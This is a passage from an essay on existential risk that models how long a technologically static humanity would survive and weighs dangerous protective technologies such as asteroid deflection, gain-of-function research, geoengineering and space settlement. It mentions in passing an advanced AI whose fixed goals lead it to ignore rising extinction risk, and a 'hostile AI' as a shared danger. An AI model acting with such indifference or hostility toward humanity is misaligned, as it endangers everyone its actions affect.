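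The generation that sends out the first interstellar settlers, or alters its children's genes, also decides much for later generations, and some such choices are unavoidable. The fairest halt to progress would be one that each generation could end, and in which people stayed as they were because they liked it. Torres does not say why progress stops, and the society's value depends heavily on the reason. If nothing more was worth inventing, nobody would lose anything. Bostrom mentions a regime that blocks new technology by watching everyone constantly and controlling their minds with drugs. A billion years under that regime would not be the future Torres described, however long people lived.

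## How long a static humanity would last

Torres stipulates that the static society lasts a billion years. A real one would have to survive that long with whatever dangers it faced when its technology stopped advancing. Halting technology would prevent people from inventing worse weapons, but also from inventing defences against the weapons they already have. So even someone who cares only about survival has to work out whether halting it would help.

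### Constant risk and falling risk

The blog post *Survivorship curves and existential risk* starts from a very simple model. Disasters of varying size strike λ times a year on average, and each has a probability p of killing everyone. If anyone survives, the population recovers before the next disaster. Humanity's chance of lasting t years is then

S(t) = e^(−pλt)

where e is about 2.718. Suppose a great disaster happens once a century, and one in a thousand of them is large enough to kill everyone. The hazard rate, pλ, is then 1 in 100,000 a year. Humanity has a 37% chance of lasting 100,000 years, but only about one chance in 22,000 of lasting a million. However small the hazard rate is, extinction is certain in the end if the rate never changes.

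Humanity has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if the hazard rate falls fast enough that the hazards of all future periods add up to a finite total. The table compares three futures that each have a 10% risk of extinction in the first century.

| Risk in successive centuries | Chance of lasting 10 centuries | 1,000 centuries | 10 million centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: 10%, 10%, 10%... | 35% | About zero | About zero |
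| Falling slowly: 10%, then a half, a third, a quarter of that... | 74% | 47% | 19% |
| Halving each century: 10%, 5%, 2.5%... | 81% | 81% | 81% |

When the risk halves each century, its sum over all centuries never exceeds 20%, and most of the danger is over within a few centuries. When the risk falls slowly, the sum grows without limit, and extinction is still certain eventually. But humanity would still have a 19% chance of being alive after a billion years, when the brightening Sun is likely to make the Earth uninhabitable.

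A static society could not outlive that date unless it already knew how to leave the planet or shade it by the time the society stopped developing. Its hazard rate therefore doesn't need to keep falling forever. A constant rate would do if it were low enough, but an even chance of lasting a billion years would require a rate below about 1 in 1.4 billion a year.

### Natural dangers

A low-technology humanity would have no nuclear weapons or laboratories, so most of its extinction risk would come from nature. Nobody can measure that risk directly because our species has never gone extinct, so *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) derives upper limits on it from how long humans have already lasted.

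1. Fossils show that anatomically modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years.
2. If the natural risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be only about one in a million. The risk is almost certainly lower.
3. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would be about one in ten, so the risk is probably lower than this too.
4. The genus *Homo* has existed for about two million years. Applying the one-in-ten standard to that longer record gives a limit of 1 in 870,000 a year.

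The table shows what each limit implies if the hazard rate stays constant. The last row uses the Stern Review's 0.1% a year to illustrate an industrial society that stops inventing but keeps its weapons.

| Annual risk of extinction | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | 100,000 years | 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 | 93% | 0.08% | About zero |
| 1 in 87,000 | 98.9% | 32% | 0.001% |
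| 1 in 870,000 | 99.9% | 89% | 32% |
| 1 in 1,000 (illustration) | 37% | About zero | About zero |

The natural limits are the highest extinction rates that fit the evidence, so a low-technology humanity might last much longer than the first three rows imply.

In Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' simplest model, survivorship bias changes the limits by less than a factor of two. The bias arises because only survivors can study their own past. If science takes a long time to develop, any species that dates its own fossils must have a long history, even if it survived only by luck. But they point out that if the risk were very high, the few species that developed science would mostly have done so unusually early, so they would have short histories. The bias becomes serious only if early science was practically impossible. They find that hard to believe, partly because some people in Africa were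 making art and advanced tools over 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

Our extinct relatives survived for similar lengths of time. Hominin species have typically lasted about 620,000 years in the fossil record, or 970,000 after correcting for missing fossils, and *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million. Humans also live in more places and eat more kinds of food than most mammals, which should help us survive. A million years therefore seems a reasonable guess for people who live as our ancestors did.

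Surviving for a billion years, until the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable, would be much harder. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in the past 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. At that rate, a static humanity would have to live through 33 of them, with no way to deflect an asteroid. If each had a one in ten chance of killing everyone, humanity would have about a 3% chance of surviving them all.

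The limits also cover only dangers that have not increased. Industry would have left future foragers with fewer wild animals to hunt and perhaps a much hotter climate.

### Stopping at the present level

No long record exists for a society with nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose that one nuclear war in a thousand would kill everyone. On that assumption and Kennedy's lower figure, the risk of extinction that year would have been 1 in 3,000, more than four times their highest limit on the annual risk from natural causes.

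Most years are less dangerous than 1962. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% a year, the same assumption would give a risk of 1 in 100,000, a hundredth of the figure in the last row of the table. Engineered diseases might add much more, but nobody knows how much. An industrial society that stopped developing now could have a life expectancy of a thousand years or tens of thousands.

A static society might also end without humanity going extinct. *Extinction of the human species* notes that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, across the wide range of environments people live in, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. Many wars and epidemics could destroy industry without doing that. The survivors would then have to live with less technology or rebuild it, and either way their society would no longer be static.

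Bostrom gives a more general reason to doubt that humanity would stay at one level. He pictures a band of possible technology, from the least that people need to survive at the bottom to technological maturity at the top. The longer the period, the less likely humanity is to remain inside the band. If the chance of leaving it were 1% a century, the chance of staying for a thousand centuries would be about 0.004%. The argument seems right for a society near the middle of the band, where a single war or invention can change a great deal. It is less convincing near the bottom, since humans lived there as foragers for over nine-tenths of our species' history.

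Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) reach a similar view in *Long-term trajectories of human civilization*. They distinguish four paths in which civilisation stays broadly as it is, suffers a catastrophe, changes radically through new technology, or expands into space. They find that civilisation is unlikely to stay as it is into the distant future, especially because of long-term astronomical processes. Those processes would eventually end a static society on Earth, but not for a very long time.

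In Bostrom's analogy, a rocket that hovers in mid-air only postpones its crash. It would do better to burn fuel faster for a while and escape Earth's gravity.

We can compare a foraging society to a rocket on the launch pad, where it can stand for a long time, and an industrial society that stops developing to a rocket hovering in the air. The analogy explains how a step that makes humanity less secure for a time could make it safer in the long run, but it doesn't show that present-day humanity should speed up. Engineers can calculate how much fuel a rocket should burn, but, as Bostrom says, the problem of minimising existential risk has no known solution.

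### The case that growth leads to safety

In the model of growth and safety that Leopold Aschenbrenner set out in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019), the hazard rate is

hazard = δ × C^ε / H^β

where C is the world's total consumption, H is its total output of safety goods such as pollution controls and secure laboratories, and δ is a constant. The exponents ε and β measure how strongly consumption raises the risk and safety lowers it.

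If C and H both grow tenfold, the hazard is multiplied by 10^(ε − β). If β is larger than ε, growth makes the world safer even if people never spend a larger share of their income on safety. If ε is larger than β by 0.5, the tenfold growth roughly triples the hazard.

But the share can change, because people in the model spend more of their income on safety as they grow richer, for their own sake, even if they care little about the distant future. When ε is only moderately larger than β, the risk rises at first, but this shift can then make it fall fast enough to give humanity a chance of lasting indefinitely. Aschenbrenner's *The Risks of Stagnation* concludes that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety", because a world that stopped growing during its time of perils would stay in danger until something destroyed it.

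Some evidence suggests that societies behave this way. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that the sharp rise in research spending on alternative energy may be a shift towards safety. But clean energy also benefits people soon, while much of the benefit of preventing extinction goes to other countries and later generations.

In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) begin with a case in which the hazard depends only on the level of technology. The total risk from each level is its hazard rate multiplied by the time people spend at that level. Suppose humanity must pass through a stage with a risk of 0.1% a year, after which it is safe. Its chance of getting through is about 90% if this takes a century and 95% if it takes fifty years. If humanity stays at that stage permanently, its chance of lasting indefinitely is zero.

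Faster growth can therefore raise the risk over the next few years but lower it overall. If the hazards add up to infinity either way, a temporary acceleration doesn't change whether humanity eventually destroys itself.

### Assumptions that reverse the result

Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the danger of living with existing technology "state risk" and the danger of developing new technology "transition risk". If transition risk is the main danger, stopping research removes it. Whether faster research increases the total risk depends on how steeply the risk per year rises with speed. If doubling the pace of research doubles the risk per year, the same discoveries carry the same total risk in half the time, but if it quadruples the risk per year, they carry twice as much.

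In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that permanent stagnation can lower transition risk by avoiding advanced experiments altogether, but they say that if there is any state risk, total risk is lowest at a growth rate above zero. In the abstract of the paper's December 2025 version, they say that this rate is typically positive and may easily be high.

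This conclusion depends on looking indefinitely far ahead. Suppose that continued technological development carries a one in six risk of extinction, Ord's figure for total existential risk this century, followed by complete safety. A society that stops developing avoids that risk but faces the same annual risk of extinction forever. At 0.1% a year, the static industrial society has the better chance of survival for only about 180 years. At 1 in 870,000 a year, a low-technology society has the better chance for nearly 160,000 years. Someone who wants humanity to last another 100,000 years could reasonably prefer the low-technology society to the one in six risk, even though that society is certain to die out eventually.

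Safety can also improve without growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which policy becomes more protective on a fixed timetable, whatever happens to technology. The hazard at time t is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology. If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, humanity's chance of lasting indefinitely is about 14%. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the chance is zero. If technology stands still at A = 1, their formula gives a chance of about 37%, the highest of the three. A halt is fatal in their simpler case only because nothing but new technology can change the hazard there.

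*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a pause in AI development, makes a similar assumption. During the pause, the risk from advancing stops, while the risk from existing systems falls as researchers learn more about safety. In one example, a year of safety research cuts the later hazard to about 36% of what it would have been. If every year of a permanent halt cut the hazard by the same proportion, the total hazard over all time would be finite. That may be too optimistic over long periods, because researchers who can't build anything new will probably run out of things to learn. But a society can stop developing weapons and still get better at preventing wars.

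Growth may also fail to make people safer, even if it could pay for safety measures. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) accept that acceleration can increase risk if policy fails badly enough. In the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one reader argued that countries, however rich, may spend money on war and dangerous technology because they fear conquest. Wealth would then give both sides better weapons without making either feel safe enough to stop arming.

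*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a scenario in which consumption keeps making the world more dangerous. An advanced AI whose goals were fixed before anyone realised this might do nothing about it. In one version, the risk of extinction rises by the same amount each time consumption doubles. Suppose the risk starts at 0.1% a year and rises by 0.1 percentage points every decade. Humanity then has about a 58% chance of surviving a century, compared with about 90% if consumption stops growing at the start. Both societies would eventually die out, but the growing one would probably do so much sooner.

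The result is also about speeding up or slowing down technology in general. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say it has no bearing on whether to slow particular kinds of AI development, or on how strictly to regulate the use of existing AI. Someone could accept their model and still want to ban research into more dangerous viruses while encouraging research into vaccines.

### The case that growth cannot last

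The physicist Tom Murphy argues that only low-technology ways of living are sustainable. Industrial societies use up fuels and ores that the Earth does not replace, and they damage the living world that people depend on. If he is right, an industrial society could not remain static even if it never grew, because it would keep depleting what it needs to survive.

Recycling would help, but the Earth will remain habitable for about a billion years. If the world had enough of some metal for a thousand years at the present rate of use, recycling 99% of it would make it last 100,000 years, a ten-thousandth of that time. Sunlight will last, though, and iron, aluminium and silicon are among the most common elements in the Earth's crust. An industrial society might be able to live mainly on these, but none has ever tried.

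Running out of metals would also be more likely to end industry than humanity. Murphy and Bostrom can agree that industrial civilization cannot stay in its present state forever. They disagree about whether it should scale back or try to advance to a state it can sustain.

*Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* (Wong and Bartlett, 2022) offers a different reason to expect growth to end. It starts from studies of cities, in which measures of productivity and energy use grow faster than population. This kind of growth speeds itself up. If an economy took a century to double, then fifty years, then twenty-five, and so on, it would have to double infinitely many times within two hundred years, which is impossible.

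A city escapes such a crisis through an innovation that resets its growth, but the next crisis comes sooner. Wong and Bartlett suggest that a civilisation that has become one connected global city will eventually face crises faster than it can innovate, and burn out. If it sees where it is heading in time, it may choose stability over growth, a change they call homeostatic awakening. They think this could explain why we have found no sign of alien civilisations, since those that survive would not expand far enough for us to notice them.

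*Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, a reply to Wong and Bartlett's paper, argues that they underestimate another possibility, that civilisations go through periods of reorganisation but keep growing. The absence of visible aliens cannot settle this, because we would also see none if intelligent life were rare. Falling birth rates also suggest that humanity may slow down for reasons largely unrelated to a crisis of growth. Still, if Wong and Bartlett are right, Aschenbrenner's richer and safer future may never arrive, and a society that stops growing voluntarily has the best chance of surviving.

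### Reaching a low-technology world

Some people think humanity will return to simpler lives whether it wants to or not. *Our Hunter Gatherer future* (2019) expects at least 3 °C of warming by 2100 without drastic cuts in emissions, and possibly 8 °C or more eventually. It considers civilisation unlikely to survive this. Warming on that scale would do terrible damage, but it is much harder to predict whether every industrial society would collapse. A collapse would be the worst way to reach a low-technology world, since billions of people depend on modern farming and transport for food.

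A peaceful return would have to be slow. With birth rates as low as in Geruso and Spears's projection, the population would take about 800 years to shrink to a size that foraging might support. During those centuries people would still need industry to feed themselves, and its dangers would continue. At the illustrative risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would have about a 45% chance of surviving the transition.

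Returning to simple farming would be quicker. The world supported about a billion people around 1800, most of them with little or no industrial technology. At the same fertility rate, the population would fall to that level in about 260 years, and humanity would have a 77% chance of surviving until then. Humanity could improve these odds by dismantling its most dangerous weapons first and giving up tractors and hospitals last, but each government would want the others to disarm before it did.

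The population would also have to stop falling at the right time. After centuries of having fewer than two children each, people would have to start having about twice as many just as they gave up modern medicine, to make up for the children who would die young.

### Preventing reinvention

Bostrom expects that people would eventually rebuild civilisation even after a complete collapse. Anyone who predicts otherwise has to explain why. He suggests a few possible reasons, such as the permanent destruction of a resource needed for recovery. He treats these as ways humanity could lose its potential, but someone who wants a low-technology society to last needs one of them to be true.

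Our descendants would find much less coal and oil near the surface than their ancestors did, which might slow them down, but they would also find plenty of refined metal in the ruins of cities. People foraged for nearly 300,000 years before farming began, but farming then arose independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years.

How often people reinvent dangerous technology could matter more than any natural danger. Suppose they do so once every 10,000 years on average, with a one in six chance each time that it kills everyone, and that they otherwise go back to simple lives. This adds an extinction risk of 1 in 60,000 a year, over fourteen times the limit of 1 in 870,000 for natural risk. Humanity's chance of lasting 100,000 years falls from 89% to 17%. If people reinvent the technology only once every 300,000 years on average, the chance is about 84%.

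People might refuse to reinvent dangerous technologies because they remembered what had happened, but a society that remembers how nuclear weapons nearly destroyed the world may also remember that splitting atoms releases energy. A society that forgets everything will rediscover this without knowing the danger. Medical knowledge creates the same difficulty, since the germ theory that would save many children's lives is also a first step towards making diseases more harmful.

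A shared taboo would also have to hold everywhere. If the world contained a thousand separate societies, and each had a one in a million chance of abandoning the taboo in any year, one of them would do so every thousand years on average. That society might then become powerful enough to conquer its neighbours, who would have good reason to copy it. A world authority could try to prevent this, but it would need ships, communications and probably weapons that it denied to everyone else.

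## Protective technologies that create new dangers

Most people who worry about extinction would rather build defences against particular dangers than give up modern technology. But a defence can be dangerous too. Carl Sagan illustrated this with the ancient Sicilian city of Camarina. In Skeptic's retelling, the Camarinans drained a marsh to improve public health, but the marsh had been protecting them from their enemies, who then wiped them out.

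A protective measure makes humanity safer only if it removes more risk than it adds. Let r be the risk from some natural hazard over a century, e the share of that risk that a defence removes, and m the risk that someone turns the defence into a cause of the same disaster. The defence lowers total risk only if

e × r > m

Suppose a natural hazard has a 1 in 5,000 chance of killing everyone this century, and a defence would stop it nine times out of ten. Ten countries acquire the defence, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing the disaster with it, deliberately or by accident.

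| Chance of extinction per century | Without the defence | With it |
|---|---|---|
| From nature | 2 in 10,000 | 0.2 in 10,000 |
| From misuse or accident | 0 | 10 in 10,000 |
| Total | 2 in 10,000 | 10.2 in 10,000 |

The defence works well and each country is very unlikely to misuse it, but the total risk is five times as high as before. For the defence to reduce total risk, each country's chance of misusing it would have to be below about 1 in 56,000 per century. When the natural hazard is rarer, a defence can remove less risk, so its owners have to be even less likely to misuse it.

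### Turning asteroids towards the Earth

In *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, Sagan and Ostro (1994) estimated that an asteroid at least 1.5 kilometres across would ruin agriculture and probably kill more than a billion people. They put the chance of such an impact in the next century at one in a few thousand. Averaged over time, that risk amounted to about 3,000 deaths a year, compared with some three million from tobacco at the time.

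They supported a telescope survey, whose planners expected to spend $300 million and find over 95% of the asteroids a kilometre or more across within thirty years. But they opposed building the means to deflect asteroids before anyone had found one on a collision course.

The usual proposal for deflecting an asteroid was to set off a series of nuclear explosions near it. Sagan and Ostro pointed out that the same method could push a harmless asteroid into the Earth. They thought this would be harder than making an asteroid miss, but not by orders of magnitude. A survey meant to protect people from asteroids would also help anyone who wanted to use one as a weapon. Astronomers then knew of about 100 large asteroids that cross the Earth's orbit, and about one of these per century would pass close enough for someone to redirect it. If the survey found all 2,000 or so, there would be a suitable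 one every five years on average.

Sagan and Ostro gave no figure for the chance of misuse, but thought it was probably much higher than the chance of a natural impact. If the odds against an impact are 5,000 to 1 per century, misuse is more likely than an impact once its chance exceeds about one in 500,000 a year. They doubted that international controls could ever be reliable enough, or that fear of retaliation would stop everyone. They cited Hitler, who in 1945 ordered the destruction of what his own people needed to survive.

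They proposed waiting to build a defence until it was needed, because a survey would probably give decades of warning. Suppose the ten countries in the example above built theirs only after astronomers had found an object that was going to hit the Earth. The chance of the technology existing this century would then be just 1 in 5,000, and the risk from misuse would fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 5 million. The plan is weakest against comets from the outer Solar System, which might give only a few months' warning. Comets may make up as much as a quarter of the serious impact hazard. Sagan and Ostro thought that a defence against long-period comets was probably unaffordable and would create even less acceptable risks.

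Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, written for philanthropists, argues that Sagan exaggerated the danger. An asteroid is a poor weapon for most purposes because it can be used only once, it may destroy the attacker's friends and the territory he wants, and other countries can see it coming. An asteroid moving as fast as the fastest known ones would still take over 24 days to cover the average distance from Mars to the Earth. A study by the research organisation RAND found that an attacker would wait months, at best, between deciding to strike and hitting the target.

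Defenders also have an advantage, because the attacker must hit one small planet, while a defender with the same technology can undo the attack by pushing the asteroid almost anywhere else. This reverses part of Sagan and Ostro's case for waiting. Once one country can deflect asteroids, it may be safer if others can too, provided they notice an attack in time.

None of this would deter someone who wanted to kill everyone, but Founders Pledge expects such a person to choose something cheaper, such as a contagious disease. That seems right for a terrorist group, which could hardly build a space programme, but it is less reassuring about a dictator who already controls one. In 1964 the space writers Dandridge Cole and Donald Cox proposed capturing an asteroid to use as a "planetoid bomb", and suggested that the victims might mistake the attack for a natural catastrophe. Astronomers who track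 nearly all the large asteroids would be much less likely to make that mistake.

The survey has also lowered the estimated risk of a natural impact, which deflection is meant to prevent. Astronomers have now found about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids over a kilometre across, and none of these is on course to hit the Earth in the next century. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord puts the chance that an asteroid between one and ten kilometres wide will hit the Earth this century at about 1 in 120,000. He considers an impact caused by humans extremely unlikely but thinks it may still be a bigger risk than a natural one.

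In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres across that orbits a larger one. Shortly before the impact, the political scientist Daniel Deudney warned in Open Forum's *Planet wars* that success would demonstrate a destructive power far beyond that of nuclear weapons. The impact shortened the asteroid's orbit by about 33 minutes, but this required changing its speed by less than three millimetres per second. An asteroid a kilometre across would have about 300 times the mass, so the same collision would change its speed by only about a hundredth of a millimetre per second. DART showed that people can move a small asteroid, but they are still far from being able to aim a large one at the Earth.

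The test also showed that an asteroid can be deflected without nuclear weapons. With years of warning, a heavy spacecraft may be enough to deflect a small asteroid, and governments may need nuclear explosives only for the largest or most imminent threats. This matters because keeping nuclear weapons ready for asteroids could make war more likely. In *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection*, Baum (2019) judges, with low confidence, that nuclear deflection would tend to increase risk overall. The effects on war depend on how governments react to each other, which is much harder to predict than an asteroid's orbit.

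The European Space Agency launched a spacecraft called Hera in October 2024 to examine the effects of DART, and China has announced its own deflection test. Deudney wants to keep deflection available, since an asteroid will hit the Earth eventually, but he wants a consortium of leading states to have the sole legal right to move asteroids. Its staff would come from the members' armed forces. If the consortium broke up, several states would have the technology, but he thinks the members would have a strong incentive to keep it together as long as it only dealt with asteroids. A consortium would also make it harder for one country to redirect an asteroid in secret.

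### Research on dangerous pathogens

Some scientists modify viruses to learn which ones might start a pandemic, hoping to help others recognise dangerous strains in nature and prepare vaccines. But a modified virus could escape from the laboratory and cause a pandemic.

In 2014, the American public health researchers Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated how likely research that makes influenza more transmissible was to cause a pandemic. From American records, they calculated that someone caught an infection about twice in every thousand years of work in high-containment laboratories. They assumed that an infection with such a virus had a 5% to 60% chance of spreading widely. Multiplying these figures gives roughly a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does this work. Because such a pandemic could kill a large part of humanity, the expected toll was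 between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory per year.

Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist whose experiments were among those in dispute, replied that average accident rates do not apply to a specially designed laboratory with trained and vaccinated staff. He calculated that his laboratory's work would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby found this implausible, since 33 billion years is more than twice the age of the universe. Fouchier reached his figure by multiplying the benefits of separate precautions, but one careless or dishonest person might defeat several of them at once. Bostrom warns about this kind of hidden flaw. A fairer objection to Lipsitch and Inglesby is that they had few accidents to go on, and the best laboratories may well be a good deal safer than average.

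An accident of this kind has probably already happened. The influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977 was almost identical to strains from the 1950s, so it probably came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory remains in dispute.

As an illustration, ten laboratories working for a century (1,000 laboratory-years) would cause between 0.1 and 1 pandemic on average at Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates. If one such pandemic in 10,000 killed everyone, the research would add an extinction risk of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 over the century. Ord puts the existential risk from engineered pandemics this century at about 1 in 30. If he is right, the research would offset even the higher added risk by cutting that 1-in-30 risk by only 0.3%.

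This comparison is less favourable to the research than it looks. Published results might help someone engineer a pandemic, which could increase the larger risk too. Lipsitch has also argued that safer methods could provide many of the same benefits, so only the extra benefit of the dangerous experiments should count in their favour. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive may reject the research because of the deaths Lipsitch and Inglesby expect, whatever its effect on the risk of extinction.

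A laboratory can also give a dangerous person access to a pathogen. In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who researched anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. In 2011, a National Research Council committee found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores had come from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was someone the government employed to protect the country from anthrax. The government responded to the letters by greatly expanding biodefence research, which gave many more people access to dangerous organisms.

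American policy on the riskiest gain-of-function experiments, which give an organism new or stronger abilities, has changed several times. The government stopped funding some of them in 2014 and allowed funding to resume in 2017 under special review. On 5 May 2025, a day before a stricter system was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that went further. It ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries such as China and Iran, and suspended it elsewhere until officials had written a new policy. They had 120 days to do so, but the deadline passed in September 2025 without one.

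A pause reduces the chance of an accident only if the research does not move to a laboratory with weaker safety practices. The benefits lost depend on which projects officials stop. That summer, the National Institutes of Health suspended dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis, which is already common and very unlikely to start a new pandemic. A broad definition of dangerous research may therefore stop useful work for very little gain in safety, while a narrow one lets scientists argue that their own experiments fall outside it.

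### If solar geoengineering stopped

Solar geoengineering could be dangerous if people stopped using it, unlike asteroid deflection and pathogen research, which are dangerous when someone uses them badly. In the version researchers discuss most, aircraft would spread fine particles in the stratosphere to reflect some sunlight and cool the Earth. The particles fall out of the air within a year or two, but much of the carbon dioxide that causes warming stays there for centuries, so people would have to keep replacing the particles for as long as they wanted the cooling.

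If people stopped adding the reflective particles to the atmosphere, the warming they had been preventing would soon occur, an effect known as termination shock. Suppose the particles were holding off 2 °C of warming and most of it returned within ten years. The Earth would warm almost ten times as fast as it is warming now, and farmers and wildlife would have about a decade to adapt to a change that would otherwise have taken most of a century.

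A society that depended on geoengineering would have a strong reason never to stop, but a nuclear war or pandemic could leave it unable to continue. The survivors would then face sudden warming just when they were least able to cope with it. Seth Baum, Timothy Maher and Jacob Haqq-Misra call this a "double catastrophe". According to a summary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, society should choose stratospheric geoengineering if global catastrophe is more likely from climate change alone than from this combination, and otherwise reject it. This assumes that the goal is to minimise the risk of global catastrophe.

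Minimising the risk of catastrophe and minimising the risk of extinction may lead to different choices. Here is an example with invented figures.

| | Without geoengineering | With it |
|---|---|---|
| How a global catastrophe would happen | Climate change alone | Another disaster stops geoengineering, and rapid warming follows |
| Chance this century | 2% | 1% |
| Chance that it then causes extinction | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 |
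| Resulting risk of extinction | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 5,000 |

In this example, geoengineering halves the chance of catastrophe but makes extinction ten times as likely, because rapid warming would strike people who were already struggling to survive. The 1 in 50 figure should count only cases where the survivors would have lived through slower warming, since a society that collapsed without geoengineering would still face some of the danger from a hot climate.

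Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, argue that termination shock is much less likely than other researchers have made it seem. If one set of aircraft failed, people would have several months to bring in a backup set before the effects became serious. Parker and Irvine also point out that if many countries were able to maintain the cooling, a government that wanted to end it would have to persuade all the others to stop or prevent them from continuing.

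These are good reasons to think that a strike, a terrorist attack or a change of government would not cause termination shock. But Parker and Irvine say only that the system should withstand "all but the most extreme catastrophes", and those are the main worry for someone concerned with extinction. A nuclear war that destroyed the powerful countries might also destroy their aircraft, backup hardware and trained crews. The double catastrophe could therefore still happen, though it would take a larger initial disaster than critics of geoengineering had often assumed.

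Backup systems also protect people only if governments pay for them. In an online discussion of the paper, Andy Parker (2018) said that geoengineering could still be vulnerable if people did not choose to make it robust. He agreed that any plan to use it must treat termination shock as a central concern. Governments might find it hard to keep funding spare equipment for a century if nobody had ever needed it.

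Using less geoengineering would also limit the shock. If the particles held off 0.5 °C instead of 2 °C, a sudden stop would cause only a quarter of the warming. Some supporters propose a temporary programme that would be phased out gradually. This works only if people also cut emissions. If they burned more fossil fuel because the particles kept temperatures down, they would need more particles every year, and a sudden stop would cause more warming.

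The danger therefore depends on how much warming the geoengineering programme hides and what might interrupt it. Scientific American's *When Global Catastrophes Collide* similarly argues that researchers have to study such catastrophes together, because their interactions may determine whether geoengineering is a good idea. A more recent paper, *Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics*, still describes a debate over how serious termination shock would be and how well people could manage it.

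### Settling other worlds

Elon Musk, founder of the rocket company SpaceX, has argued that living on several planets would safeguard humanity if a catastrophe struck the Earth. This seems like insurance. If the Earth and Mars each had a 10% chance of losing all their people in a century, and the two disasters were independent, the chance of losing both populations would be only 1%.

Many disasters would affect both Earth and Mars. Suppose that six of the Earth's ten percentage points of risk come from dangers that would also reach Mars, such as a hostile AI, and the other four from dangers confined to the Earth. A settlement that could survive alone 90% of the time would then reduce total risk from 10% to about 6.4%. It would make humanity safer only if the new dangers it created, such as war between planets, added less than 3.6 percentage points of risk.

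In a 2018 Nautilus article, Émile Torres argues in four steps that it would add more, at least once people had spread far enough.

1. People on different worlds would change, through natural selection and by altering their own bodies and minds. Their cultures, languages and religions would change too, until they could hardly understand each other.
2. Groups that did not understand each other would not trust each other. Each would arm for its own defence, its neighbours would see this as a threat and arm as well, and war could follow even if everyone wanted peace. Political scientists call this the security dilemma.
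3. On Earth, a government can solve the problem by enforcing the law. No government could do this across interstellar space. Gliese 581 d, one of the nearer planets that Torres considers, is about 20 light-years away, so police travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take some 80 years to arrive.
4. Threats of retaliation would not keep the peace either. With billions of species in space, the victim of an attack might not know whom to retaliate against. A group that merely feared a future attack might therefore strike first.

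Torres's longer paper in the journal *Futures*, as quoted in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), concludes that "every second of delayed colonization" is immensely desirable.

Torres drew on Deudney, whose book *Dark Skies* (2020) focuses more on our own Solar System. Deudney thinks asteroids would make much better weapons for people living off Earth. Someone on Earth who dropped a large asteroid on it would suffer from the ruined climate, but someone on Mars would not. Settlers would also move asteroids routinely for mining, and Mars is closer to the main asteroid belt and has weaker gravity. Deudney wants people to put off settling space for at least several centuries, though he accepts that humanity must eventually leave Earth to survive.

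Founders Pledge accepts that the risk from asteroids may rise if people settle the Solar System, but expects advanced civilisations to have better weapons than rocks. It also questions whether settlers would see the whole Earth as an enemy, since people on Mars might keep their ties to particular countries and want to capture the Earth's resources rather than ruin them. A critique of Deudney's book in The Space Review also says that asteroids would make poor weapons, and objects that he does not compare the threats to the Earth with and without space settlements.

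The Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković defends settlement in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres. Like MacAskill and Assadi, he thinks that interstellar distances would favour defenders over invaders. It would also be easier to take unused resources from billions of undefended stars than to invade a settled one. People who wanted to spread a religion or an ideology could do so by radio with less effort than by invasion.

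This is a strong reply to the idea of wars for plunder, but a weaker one to the fear of a first strike. A group that attacks out of fear is not trying to take anything and does not need to send an army. Ćirković thinks such fears come from our evolutionary past and that beings who were no longer biological would probably be more peaceful. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects other causes of war to dominate. But neither he nor Torres can know much about the motives of such beings, and a person deciding whether to take a risk on behalf of all humanity cannot assume that they would be peaceful.

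Ćirković is more convincing about the weapons Torres imagined that could destroy whole galaxies. He calculates that pulling apart the stars of the Milky Way would take at least ten million years and as much energy as converting more than 3,000 Suns completely into energy. A weapon that only had to destroy one planet would need far less.

He also accuses Torres of treating very different kinds of settlement alike. A message takes minutes or hours to cross the Solar System, less time than one took to cross the thirteen American states in 1787, so distance alone would not prevent a government from including settlements on Mars. The trouble Torres expects applies mainly to settlements many light-years apart, so it is a poor reason not to build the first one on Mars. Deudney's warning about asteroids applies most directly to those early settlements, since hostile groups within the Solar System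 would be close enough to attack each other.

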